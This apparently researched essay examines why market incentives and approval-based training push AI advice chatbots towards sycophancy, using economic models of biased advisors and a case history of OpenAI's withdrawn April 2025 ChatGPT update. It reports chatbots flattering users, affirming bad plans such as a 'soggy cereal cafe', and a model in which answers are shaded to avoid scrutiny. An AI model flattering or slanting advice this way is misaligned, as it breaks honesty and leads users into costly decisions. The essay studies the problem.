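# Market incentives for agreeable AI advisors and how they might be countered

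## What agreeable AI advice is and how its makers measure success

In AI, sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user more than the evidence warrants. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing. People ask them for personal advice as well as help with homework and computer code. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes users asking whether to take a job, how to talk to someone they are attracted to or whether to move halfway across the world. Telling these people what they hope to hear may please them but leave them worse off. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), had endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

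In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for gain. Most AI researchers leave out the motive, because nobody can directly observe what a model intends, if it intends anything. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, treat sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output. They reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition. Some papers define it as agreement with a false claim, others as excessive praise, and others as withheld criticism. They classify sycophancy by whether the output favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or subtly. In advice, most sycophancy takes one of three forms: agreement with the user's view, flattering tone or slanted content.

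### Agreement, flattery and slant

Agreement is the easiest to define, at least where a question has a right answer. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the correct answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts an answer as sycophantic agreement when *y* = *c* although *c* ≠ *y\**. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model confirms it, the agreement is sycophantic. If the user had said 6, confirming it would have been genuine agreement.

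Most advice has no *y\** to look up, so researchers need another baseline. Atwell and colleagues, as summarised by Ye and colleagues, propose comparing the model with an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability. A user's opinion can be evidence, so some movement towards it may be reasonable. Suppose a model would give a business plan a 30 percent chance of success, and the owner's optimism justifies raising that to 35. If the model raises its estimate to 70 after hearing from her, 35 of the 40 points of movement are sycophancy. The difficulty is deciding what the ideal reasoner would have said.

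*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes agreement, which is whether a model adopts the user's position, from praise, which is how favourably it judges that position, the user's work or the user. A model can praise without agreeing, for example by calling a question brilliant and then correcting the mistake in it.

Slanted content is harder to notice. The model picks evidence that favours the user's leaning, leaves out alternatives or accepts a doubtful framing, yet every sentence may be true. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for model behaviour, lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways an assistant could steer a user. An omission is harder to check than a false statement because the user would first have to know what was missing.

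The forms overlap in practice. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for output that affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. Their example is a user who writes "I think I did something wrong". If the model replies that she did nothing wrong, it contradicts her but probably tells her what she wanted to hear.

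### One question, four answers

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she plans to leave her job and open a café. Her savings will cover five months of losses, but she expects the café to lose money for twelve. She says she thinks the plan is sound and asks whether it is. Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | What kind of reply it is |
|---|---|
| "Yes, the plan is sound. Go ahead." | Agreement with her view, against her own figures |
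| "Running a café would give you independence. A good location and some early publicity will help you build a regular trade." | Slanted content: nothing false, but no word about the money |
| "What an inspired idea. You obviously have a gift for business! Your savings do run out seven months too early, though." | Flattering tone around a correct answer |
| "I can see why this appeals to you, and a forecast is the right place to start. But your savings run out seven months before the café pays its way, so I wouldn't resign until you have closed that gap." | Tactful disagreement |

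The fourth reply is warm but not sycophantic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between warmth and sycophancy, using the example of a user who likes a bad poem. The paper borrows the idea of conversational receptiveness from social psychology, where it means language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other person's perspective, hedges and looks for common ground, but may still disagree completely. The paper calls this combination "receptive independence". Flatterers also acknowledge and hedge, so counting kind phrases is a poor way to detect sycophancy.

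Developers and experimenters can deliberately separate an AI's tone from whether it agrees with the user. For the experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), the researchers built one AI to support users' views, another to stay neutral and a third to challenge them, and gave all three identical instructions on tone. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its *Model Spec* of April 2025, under which an assistant may empathise with the reasons for a user's opinion but should not change its stance solely to agree. OpenAI also rules out white lies. If a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him, the assistant may offer sympathy and ideas for rebuilding trust, but may not promise that she will.

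Agreement can also be justified. If the savings in the café example covered eighteen months, "Yes, the plan is sound" could be an honest answer, though identical to the sycophantic one. A better check than the wording is to ask again while stating the opposite opinion. If the woman says she fears the plan is reckless, and the chatbot now calls it reckless on the same figures, the verdict came from her opinion.

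### How approval gets into training

A model can learn to flatter from the way developers score its answers, even if no one instructs it to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training process. The company starts with a base model, which has already learned general patterns of language from text, and trains it on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt. OpenAI rates them and adjusts the model to make the higher-rated kind of response more likely and the lower-rated kind less likely.

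The ratings come from reward signals, which are scores for qualities the developer wants. The signals OpenAI lists are correctness, helpfulness, safety, fit with its own rules and whether users like the answer. Developers can include human preferences in two ways. They commonly ask raters to choose the better of two answers, then train a second model to predict such choices so that it can score new answers without a person present. They can also use feedback from the product's users, collected through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a reply.

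Both routes record the reader's immediate reaction. The woman with the café plan presses a button within a minute or so, long before she could know whether the advice was any good.

How much this matters depends on the weight that approval carries against the other signals. Take a simplified case with two signals, accuracy and approval, each scored from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the weight on approval:

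reward = (1 − *w*) × accuracy + *w* × approval

In an invented example, the tactful reply scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, and the agreeing reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w*, the weight on approval, is 0.3, the tactful reply earns 0.71 and the agreeing one 0.62, so training favours tact. If *w* is 0.5, the scores are 0.65 and 0.70, and training favours agreement. The order changes at a weight of about 0.43. Real training uses more than two signals, but the example shows how a developer can tip a model towards agreement while still rewarding accuracy. If users preferred the accurate reply, more weight on approval would do no damage, because both signals would favour that reply.

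### What makers measure, and what they miss

Developers also use users' reactions to decide which model to release. The standard method is the A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average, so a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version. OpenAI first tries a new model on fixed sets of questions, checks its safety and lets expert staff talk to it. It then runs A/B tests on a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

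This method is hard to beat for finding causes, but it can only find the causes of what the company records. A test might prove that a new version brings more people back but not show why they return. A two-week test would also end too early to record the café running out of money in its fifth month.

Patterns of use are one kind of engagement metric, a measure of how much people use a product. Daily active users counts the people who open it on a given day, time spent measures how long they use it, and the return rate is the share who come back within a day, a week or a month. These metrics are easy to collect and cover all users, including the many who never press a feedback button.

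Each of these measures is an ambiguous sign of good advice. A long session may mean that the user found the conversation valuable, or that she couldn't get a straight answer. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also expects people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps to subscribe.

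That reasoning is sound for tasks whose results the user can see. Someone whose spreadsheet formula fails will notice, and may try another chatbot next time. The reasoning is weaker for advice, because people may return to an advisor who is useful or to one who is merely pleasant, and a company can't tell which from return visits or subscription renewals. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem after the 2025 update, when it said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, and not only whether users liked an answer in the moment.

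### Why users seldom find out whether advice was good

Users could correct for all this if they learned which advice was bad and took their business elsewhere. Economists call this threat of losing customers reputational discipline. It works tolerably for restaurants, but advice is closer to a credence good, something whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after using it.

Cheng and colleagues point out that personal and social questions lack a ground truth to compare answers with, which makes it hard for users or developers to spot social sycophancy in any single reply. If the advice has a visible outcome, it may come late and have several possible causes. If the café closes, its owner can blame the rent, the weather or the new coffee chain across the road, and may not think of the conversation from last spring. If it survives, that doesn't prove the advice was good, since bad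 plans sometimes work. Either way, she can't see what would have happened if she had kept her job. A man whom a chatbot encourages to break off a friendship has even less to go on, because he can't see whether he and his friend would have reconciled.

People who don't find out whether advice was right have to judge it by other cues. One is the reasons given, since a reader can decide whether she accepts them, as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) observes. But the slanted reply about the café gave reasons too. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit users who turned to AI for legal help, argues that such guidance seems credible because of its form, not because it has been checked. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) considers how people might judge an advisor without ever learning the right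 answer. A date, for example, may prompt a vague memory that the reader can check it against, while a choice between two options gives her less to check. She may also go by how confident the advisor sounds when it agrees with her, which is the worst cue for anyone worried about sycophancy because it makes agreement look like competence.

The makers of AI advisors also have limited evidence of how their advice turns out. Anthropic notes that its study of guidance conversations relies on chat transcripts, which don't show what people did afterwards. It proposes follow-up interviews, which would help but cost far more than counting clicks.

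### Who wants the agreeable answer

Advisors biased their advice long before chatbots existed, and for more than one reason. One kind of bias, a payer conflict, arises because someone other than the reader pays for the advice and wants a certain answer. For example, a sell-side analyst works at a brokerage or investment bank and publishes research on companies for investors. The bank may also hope to earn fees from those companies, for instance by selling their new shares, and a harsh report could lose it that business. The analyst therefore has a reason to be optimistic even if the investor badly wants the truth.

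The woman with the café plan might pay for her chatbot by monthly subscription, with no café supplier or landlord paying for a favourable verdict. Any bias in the advice would then favour the answer she hopes for, because she rewards answers she enjoys with a thumbs-up and by renewing her subscription. This is audience demand, meaning bias that arises because the recipient of the advice prefers to hear a certain answer.

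Payer conflicts and audience demand can occur together. An analyst may face pressure both from the bank's other business and from investors who own a share and enjoy reading that it will rise. A chatbot whose maker took money from café suppliers would have a payer conflict as well as audience demand. But the two problems call for different remedies. A rule that separates the analyst's pay from the bank's other business removes the outside interest. Making readers pay for the advice is another obvious remedy for the analyst's problem, but the chatbot subscriber already pays, and there is no outside interest to remove. Disclosure is also more clearly useful against a payer conflict. A warning that a bank wants a company's business may tell the investor something new and gives her a reason to discount the report. It is less clear what the subscriber should do with a warning that her chatbot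 tends to agree with her, particularly if she believes that she is right this time.

Chatbot makers compete for approval and return visits from people who often can't tell whether the advice was good. The main question is whether that competition, and the metrics makers use to judge their success, reward agreeable advice over accurate advice, and if so, which market or legal measures could counter that incentive. A second question is whether each remedy that worked on analysts or other human advisors did so by removing a payer's influence or by changing what the audience rewards.

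## When competition rewards honest advice and when it rewards flattery

Economists usually expect competition to improve products, but concern for reputation makes advisers more accurate only if clients want the truth and can recognise it. Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), in *Competition and Bias*, call the theory ambiguous and test it on stock analysts whose employers had merged. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) likewise asks whether market forces, acting through AI companies or their users, will make chatbot sycophancy more common or more harmful.

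The case for competition is strongest when the conflict of interest comes from a third party who pays for biased information. Hong and Kacperczyk summarise a 2006 model by Besley and Prat in which a politician or company pays news outlets to suppress a damaging story. Suppose the story is worth $1 million to an outlet that publishes it alone. If ten outlets have the story and nine keep quiet, the tenth can still earn $1 million by publishing. The payer therefore has to offer each outlet $1 million, or $10 million in all, and each new outlet adds another $1 million. More outlets also improve the odds that at least one has an editor who refuses bribes, and once she publishes, the others have little reason to stay silent.

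All of this assumes that readers want the story. If they would rather not hear it, the tenth outlet has nothing to gain by publishing it when the others don't.

### Readers who like to hear that they are right

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy slanting. Newspapers in the model can slant a story without printing anything false, by choosing which facts to include. When unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, for example, one paper might run the headline "Recession Fears Grow" above a photograph of a queue for benefits, while another might run "Turnaround in Sight" and quote a cheerful stock market strategist.

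A reader's satisfaction in the model is

satisfaction = basic value of news − *h* × (news − data)² − *f* × (news − belief)² − price

where *h* is how much she dislikes slant and *f* is how much she dislikes contradiction. The news that satisfies her most is a weighted average of the data and her belief:

news = (*h* × data + *f* × belief) / (*h* + *f*)

Suppose the data point to economic growth of 1 percent and she believes it will be 3 percent. If she dislikes slant and contradiction equally, her ideal newspaper reports 2 percent. If she dislikes slant three times as much as contradiction, it reports 1.5 percent. If she doesn't mind contradiction at all, *f* is zero and it reports 1 percent, as in the data.

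A single newspaper gives readers this ideal mixture because it can charge more for news they enjoy more. If a second paper enters and all readers hold the same belief, both papers choose the same slant as the single paper did, because moving closer to the data would please readers less. Competition only lowers the price, to zero in the model.

The result changes when readers disagree. Suppose their beliefs range evenly from −1 to +1, the data show 0, and readers dislike slant as much as they dislike being contradicted. A single paper aims at the average belief and prints 0, provided that opinions aren't so far apart that it stops serving some readers. Two papers aim at −1.5 and +1.5, beyond even their most extreme readers, and so print −0.75 and +0.75. Similar papers have to undercut each other on price, so each moves away from the other to charge more, until moving further would lose more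 revenue from departing readers than the higher price would bring in. In this case, competition makes the news a typical reader sees more slanted.

People who read both newspapers benefit because the two slant by omission in opposite directions, so each prints the facts the other leaves out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers matter more for accuracy than competition does.

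That benefit probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. A newspaper prints one edition for many readers, but a chatbot answers each user separately and can slant its answer towards whatever she has just said. If the woman with the café plan sounds optimistic to two rival chatbots, both may slant their answers towards her optimism and leave out the same facts. Since each answer is written only for her, the model's result for readers who agree with each other then applies, and competition lowers the price but doesn't change the slant.

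In the model, the pleasure of confirmation counts as a real benefit and readers know from experience roughly what they are buying, so nobody has cheated them. But the model leaves out decisions that readers make based on what they read, such as resigning from a job. With advice, most of the harm would come from such decisions.

### When agreement looks like competence

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that slant can arise even if readers want only the truth. Readers in the model can't tell a good source from a mediocre one, so they judge each source by what it reports.

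Suppose a client thinks there is an 80 percent chance that A is true and a 20 percent chance that B is. A perfectly informed advisor will report A whenever it is true, which is 80 percent of the time. A mediocre advisor gets evidence that is right 70 percent of the time and honestly reports what it indicates. She will report A 62 percent of the time, which combines the cases where A is true and her evidence is right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56) with those where B is true and her evidence is wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06).

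So the perfect advisor is more likely than the mediocre one to report A. Hearing A multiplies the odds that the advisor is perfect by 0.80/0.62, or about 1.29, while hearing B multiplies them by 0.20/0.38, or about 0.53. A client who began with even odds would put the chance of a perfect advisor at 56 percent after hearing A and 34 percent after hearing B. The client is applying the rules of probability correctly, but this gives a mediocre advisor whose evidence points to B a reason to report A.

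The advisor will not suppress more than about 47 percent of her findings for B. At that rate she would report A 80 percent of the time, as the perfect advisor does, so her report would reveal nothing about her quality and she would gain nothing by suppressing more.

An advisor whose client will later learn the truth has more reason to be right. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model predicts less bias where readers get independent evidence of what happened. But feedback doesn't change what the 70 percent advisor reports. When her evidence points to B, the client's prior still makes A 63 percent likely, so she would report A even if the truth were certain to come out. Feedback works on advisors whose evidence is stronger than the client's prior. If her evidence were right 90 percent of the time, a finding for B would make B 69 percent likely. She would still look better by reporting A if the truth never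 came out, but she does better by reporting B if it is likely enough to come out. The break-even chance is about 30 percent if the client starts with even odds on her quality and takes reports at face value.

Competition can help by raising the chance that the client learns the truth. Suppose that chance is 20 percent with one advisor in the market, and 40 percent with an independent rival who might expose a bad report. The 90 percent advisor would then switch from shading to honesty when the rival arrived. This is the best theoretical argument that competition could discipline chatbots too, but it applies only where a rival could show that the advice was wrong, which usually wouldn't be possible for the café or a broken friendship.

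Cummins and Nyman (2005) are more pessimistic about competition in *The Dark Side of Competitive Pressure*. In their model of investment management, firms know more than their customers, but when that advantage is small, competitive pressure may stop them from using information that contradicts what customers already believe. Cummins and Nyman (2002) assume fully rational people and no agency problems in the working-paper version, so neither foolish customers nor a payer conflict can explain the result. An advisor who knows only slightly more than the client is therefore under the most pressure to agree. Chatbots are often in that position when they give personal advice, because a user asking about her marriage knows far more about it than she can type into a chat window.

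### Bosses who reward agreement by accident

Rewarding an AI advisor with a thumbs-up button is like paying an employee for an opinion that nobody can check, an older problem in the economics of employment. Suppose a manager wants to know what a repair will cost. Her rough guess is $100,000, and an engineer could produce a better estimate if he worked at it. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains that if nobody will ever learn the right figure, she can judge his effort only by comparing his estimate with hers. This test makes some sense because careful work should bring his estimate closer to the truth, and her guess is also somewhere near the truth, so on average careful work brings the two closer together.

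But a bonus for closeness also rewards the engineer for finding out what she thinks. If his work points to $140,000 and he hears that she expects $100,000, he can increase his bonus by reporting $120,000. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this desire to conform can arise from the firm's own need to motivate effort, even if the manager isn't vain and nobody enjoys agreement. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, giving up some effort in exchange for honesty.

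Like the manager, users who rate a chatbot's advice often can't check the answer, so they compare it with what they already think. For an AI developer, the equivalent of dropping the bonus would be to give user approval less weight in training. This has a drawback too, because approval carries some information about whether an answer was clear and useful.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that firms don't have to choose between effort and honesty, and show that optimally designed contracts can secure both. This is a good reply to Prendergast, but rewarding an AI advisor for thumbs-up ratings is very different from using such a contract.

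*Why Yes Men* raises a different objection. If the model were right, the manager would hide her opinion until the engineer had reported, but bosses surrounded by yes-men usually make their views known. The post suggests that these bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Chatbot users also reveal their opinions early, often in the question itself, though probably for more ordinary reasons, such as finding it hard to describe a plan they are excited about without sounding excited.

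Nyman and Cummins (2013) found in *Yes Men in Tournaments* that competing for rewards based on rank can turn employees into yes-men, whose investment decisions agree too much with preconceived notions. An A/B test between versions of a chatbot is similar in some ways. The versions aren't trying to please anyone, but if users prefer agreement and the company releases whichever version they prefer, the more agreeable one will tend to win.

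### Users who check only the surprising answers

Sycophancy can also be profitable when agreement earns no reward. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) begins with a company that advertises how well its model does on a subject such as graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about tax or her business doesn't know whether the model is equally good at that. The company wants her to believe it is, because she will leave once she becomes convinced it isn't.

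Cheng and Reshidi find that a company can gain by making its model disagree with the woman more than the evidence warrants, the opposite of what Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument suggests. The difference arises because the answers they study are estimates on a continuous scale rather than a choice between A and B. Suppose the woman expects 100 customers a day at her café, and the evidence a chatbot has points to 60. A sensible estimate moves from her expectation towards the evidence, and moves further if the evidence is more reliable. A strong model that gives the evidence a weight of 0.9 would estimate 64, while a weak one that gives it a weight of 0.3 would estimate 88. Honest answers from a weak model therefore stay close to what the user expected, so an answer far from that expectation is a sign of quality. A company with a weak model can make it look better by exaggerating, for instance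 by training it to answer 80 where its honest estimate is 88.

Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the user's prior belief than the model's own best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is further away. The company chooses a general policy in training, before it knows what anyone will ask. It wants to minimise a loss of reputation, which has three parts:

loss = mismatch + *D* × (average chance of a check) + average of [chance of a check × (answer − honest estimate)²] / 2*v*

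The mismatch is the difference between the overall pattern of the model's answers and the pattern that a model as good as advertised would produce. It can reveal that a model is weak even if the user never checks anything. The middle part is the damage to the model's reputation when users check its honest answers, since a weak model's honest answers tend to be further from the truth. *D* is the average damage per check. The last part is the extra damage when a check exposes a distorted answer. It grows with the square of the distortion and is larger when *v*, the uncertainty that would remain with a model as good as advertised, is small.

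If users check every answer at the same rate, the middle part is the same whatever the company does. The company then exaggerates to reduce the mismatch until the risk of exposure outweighs the gain. Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with an advertised model that gives its evidence a weight of 0.97 and an actual model that gives it 0.3. By their formulas, the company multiplies each departure from the user's belief by about 1.8 if nobody checks, 1.19 if users check a quarter of answers, and 1.06 if they check all of them. The factor always stays above 1 because a very small exaggeration makes the model look noticeably better and adds almost no risk of exposure.

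Users may instead accept answers that match their expectations and check the ones that surprise them. The middle part of the loss then depends on the answer, and the company can reduce it by keeping answers close to what the user believes. In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance that a user checks rises from zero for a fully expected answer to about a quarter for a very surprising one. The company's best policy is then to give sycophantic answers for about 85 percent of the model's estimates and to exaggerate only the most surprising ones.

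The size of that effect depends heavily on the numbers used. When the advertised model is near-perfect and the one in use is weak, *D* is enormous. A typical check then cuts the odds that the model is as good as advertised by a factor of roughly 15,000, so the company will do almost anything to avoid one. Sycophancy fades if the model is nearly as good as advertised. It also fades if the model is nearly useless, because its honest estimates would all be so close to the user's belief that the company has to spread them out.

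Cheng and Reshidi use their theory to explain why sycophancy differs between topics. They cite Çelebi and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to adopt a self-described expert's wrong answer in international law than in elementary mathematics. The finding fits their theory, but it could have a simpler explanation, which is that models defer more to claimed experts in law because their own knowledge of it is weaker.

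The theory assumes that users know the company's policy for shaping answers, which is a strong assumption when they don't know how good the model is. It also takes their checking habits as given, although Cheng and Reshidi show that such habits can be reasonable. If an employee's boss will blame her only for departing from the usual practice, she has good reason to check only the answers that recommend departing from it.

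If Cheng and Reshidi are right, a model would still have an incentive to be sycophantic even if training didn't reward agreement. They also conclude that no pattern of checking makes the model fully honest, though in their example checking every answer leaves an exaggeration of only 6 percent. In practice, hardly anyone will check every answer, and people are least likely to check the ones they like.

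### How much flattery sells

The models disagree about why an advisor would flatter, but in most of them it matters a great deal whether the client ever finds out. A simple calculation, invented for illustration and not taken from any of these papers, shows how much. Let *b* be the amount of slant in a chatbot's advice, *c* the comfort that each unit of slant gives the user, and *k* the cost of the errors it leads her into. Errors grow faster than comfort, so their cost is *kb*². She notices that cost only with probability *p*. On average, the value she perceives is

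*cb* − *pkb*²

and the value she actually gets is *cb* − *kb*². The slant that maximises perceived value, and so demand, is *c*/(2*pk*). The slant that is best for her is *c*/(2*k*). If *c* and *k* are both 1, the best slant for her is 0.5, which is worth 0.25 to her. The table shows what sells instead.

| Chance that she notices the cost | Slant that sells best | Value she perceives | Value she gets |
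|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If she has a 10 percent chance of noticing, the best-selling advice has ten times as much slant as is good for her. At 50 percent it has twice as much, and she ends up exactly as well off as she would be with no slant. Below 50 percent, the best-selling advice leaves her worse off than honest advice would.

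A profit-seeking monopolist would choose the same slant as competing firms, because it could charge more for advice that users value more. But a monopolist with scruples could choose a slant of 0.5 and accept a lower profit. If a competing firm did this when *p* is 0.1, its advice would have a perceived value of 0.475, compared with 2.5 for its rival's, and at equal prices it would lose its customers. In this example, the demand for flattery exists even without competition, but refusing to meet it costs a firm more when it has competitors.

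The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. It holds *p* fixed, although a rival might raise it by exposing bad advice, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. It assumes that users take comfort at face value, although they might discount flattery they expect. It ignores later consequences, such as a user canceling her subscription or warning her friends after she discovers a serious mistake. It also counts comfort as a benefit even when the comforting belief is false. Someone who thinks false comfort is worthless would put the best slant at zero, which would widen the gap between the slant that sells best and the one that helps users most at every value of *p*. Finally, it counts only the user's own losses. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to cut off his brother, the brother is harmed too, but he isn't the customer and can't respond by canceling a subscription.

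## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that users had preferred in tests, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. This is the best-documented case of a company training a chatbot on its users' approval. Most of the evidence comes from two posts by OpenAI and from a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

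### How OpenAI came to count return visits

OpenAI began as a research organisation whose staff cared more about impressive demonstrations than audience size. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

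OpenAI was also training on what users liked. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) traced this to GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

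According to people who worked on the model, early versions trained heavily this way hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors pick which of two models' answers they prefer. Some staff warned that relying too much on such data could make the model unsafe, Schechner and colleagues reported. But it raised the number of daily users, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump.

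### The release and the rollback

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Late that month the company released an update known internally as GG, while engineers worked on the next one.

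OpenAI said the April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The update added another reward signal, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. A version called HH won, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

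Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. Altman announced that the company had improved "both intelligence and personality".

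Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that" than they realized, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima.

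By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, GG, and the rollback took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Altman posted on Tuesday that all free users had GG back and that paying users should get it soon.

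### What OpenAI said and what employees said

OpenAI and its employees agree that user approval had too much influence, though OpenAI was more cautious about how much it mattered. The company first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a second post, on 2 May, it said that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the two-signal formula given earlier, that means *w*, the weight on approval, had risen. But OpenAI said only that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that, after the release, teams examined how they had made HH and concluded that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked.

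Another possible cause was the system message. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the one launched with the update had unintended effects. OpenAI didn't say in its posts how much each change contributed, so outsiders can't tell how flattering HH would have been without the thumbs-up data.

The accounts differ more seriously on whether anyone had warned about sycophancy. OpenAI said that its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged it, although some thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Perhaps the channel didn't count as part of formal testing, but the difference affects the choice of remedy. A sycophancy test might have caught the problem if nobody had recognised it, but if the responsible team had recognised it and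 lost the argument, a test would have helped only if a bad result could stop the release.

OpenAI acknowledged that its release process had included no test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI also admitted that releasing the update because of good A/B results, despite its testers' doubts, was "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good.

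OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of daily users to the earlier version, GG, and described it as having "more balanced behavior". But Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### A less validating model meets the market

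In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold and asked for the old one back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI had taken longer to respond to complaints about flattery in April.

According to OpenAI (2026), these customers said that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and that they needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Warmth is different from agreement, but GPT-4o offered both, so its popularity can't show whether customers were paying for warmth or for sycophancy. One user told Altman on Reddit that he should treat users' strong bonds with the model "as a measure of success".

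In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alarm, and told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Schechner and colleagues reported that OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" in the spring, to deal with sycophancy.

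Turley's message is the most direct evidence that competition made OpenAI worry about a less validating model. It doesn't show that anyone proposed to reach the 5 percent goal through flattery, since faster answers or new features could also attract users. That month Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers can now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly".

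On 1 December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Google had released its Gemini 3 model in November, and Altman wanted staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation and to delay other projects, including advertising, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The code red was to last eight weeks. ChatGPT's lead was shrinking. Fortune (2026) put ChatGPT at an estimated 810 million monthly users in late 2025, when Gemini had already passed 650 million.

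In the memo, Altman also called for "better use of user signals", which Schechner and colleagues took to include one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. He gave reaching the top of LM Arena as an example of what this should achieve. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had changed its training to keep such feedback from having too much influence. Both accounts may be right, because a company can limit how much weight it gives user approval and still have a commercial reason to increase that weight later, especially if managers believe they have fixed the worst side effects.

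On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The model stayed available to outside developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, partly in response to GPT-4o's fans. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that OpenAI also removed the model because officials had found its potential for harm difficult to contain.

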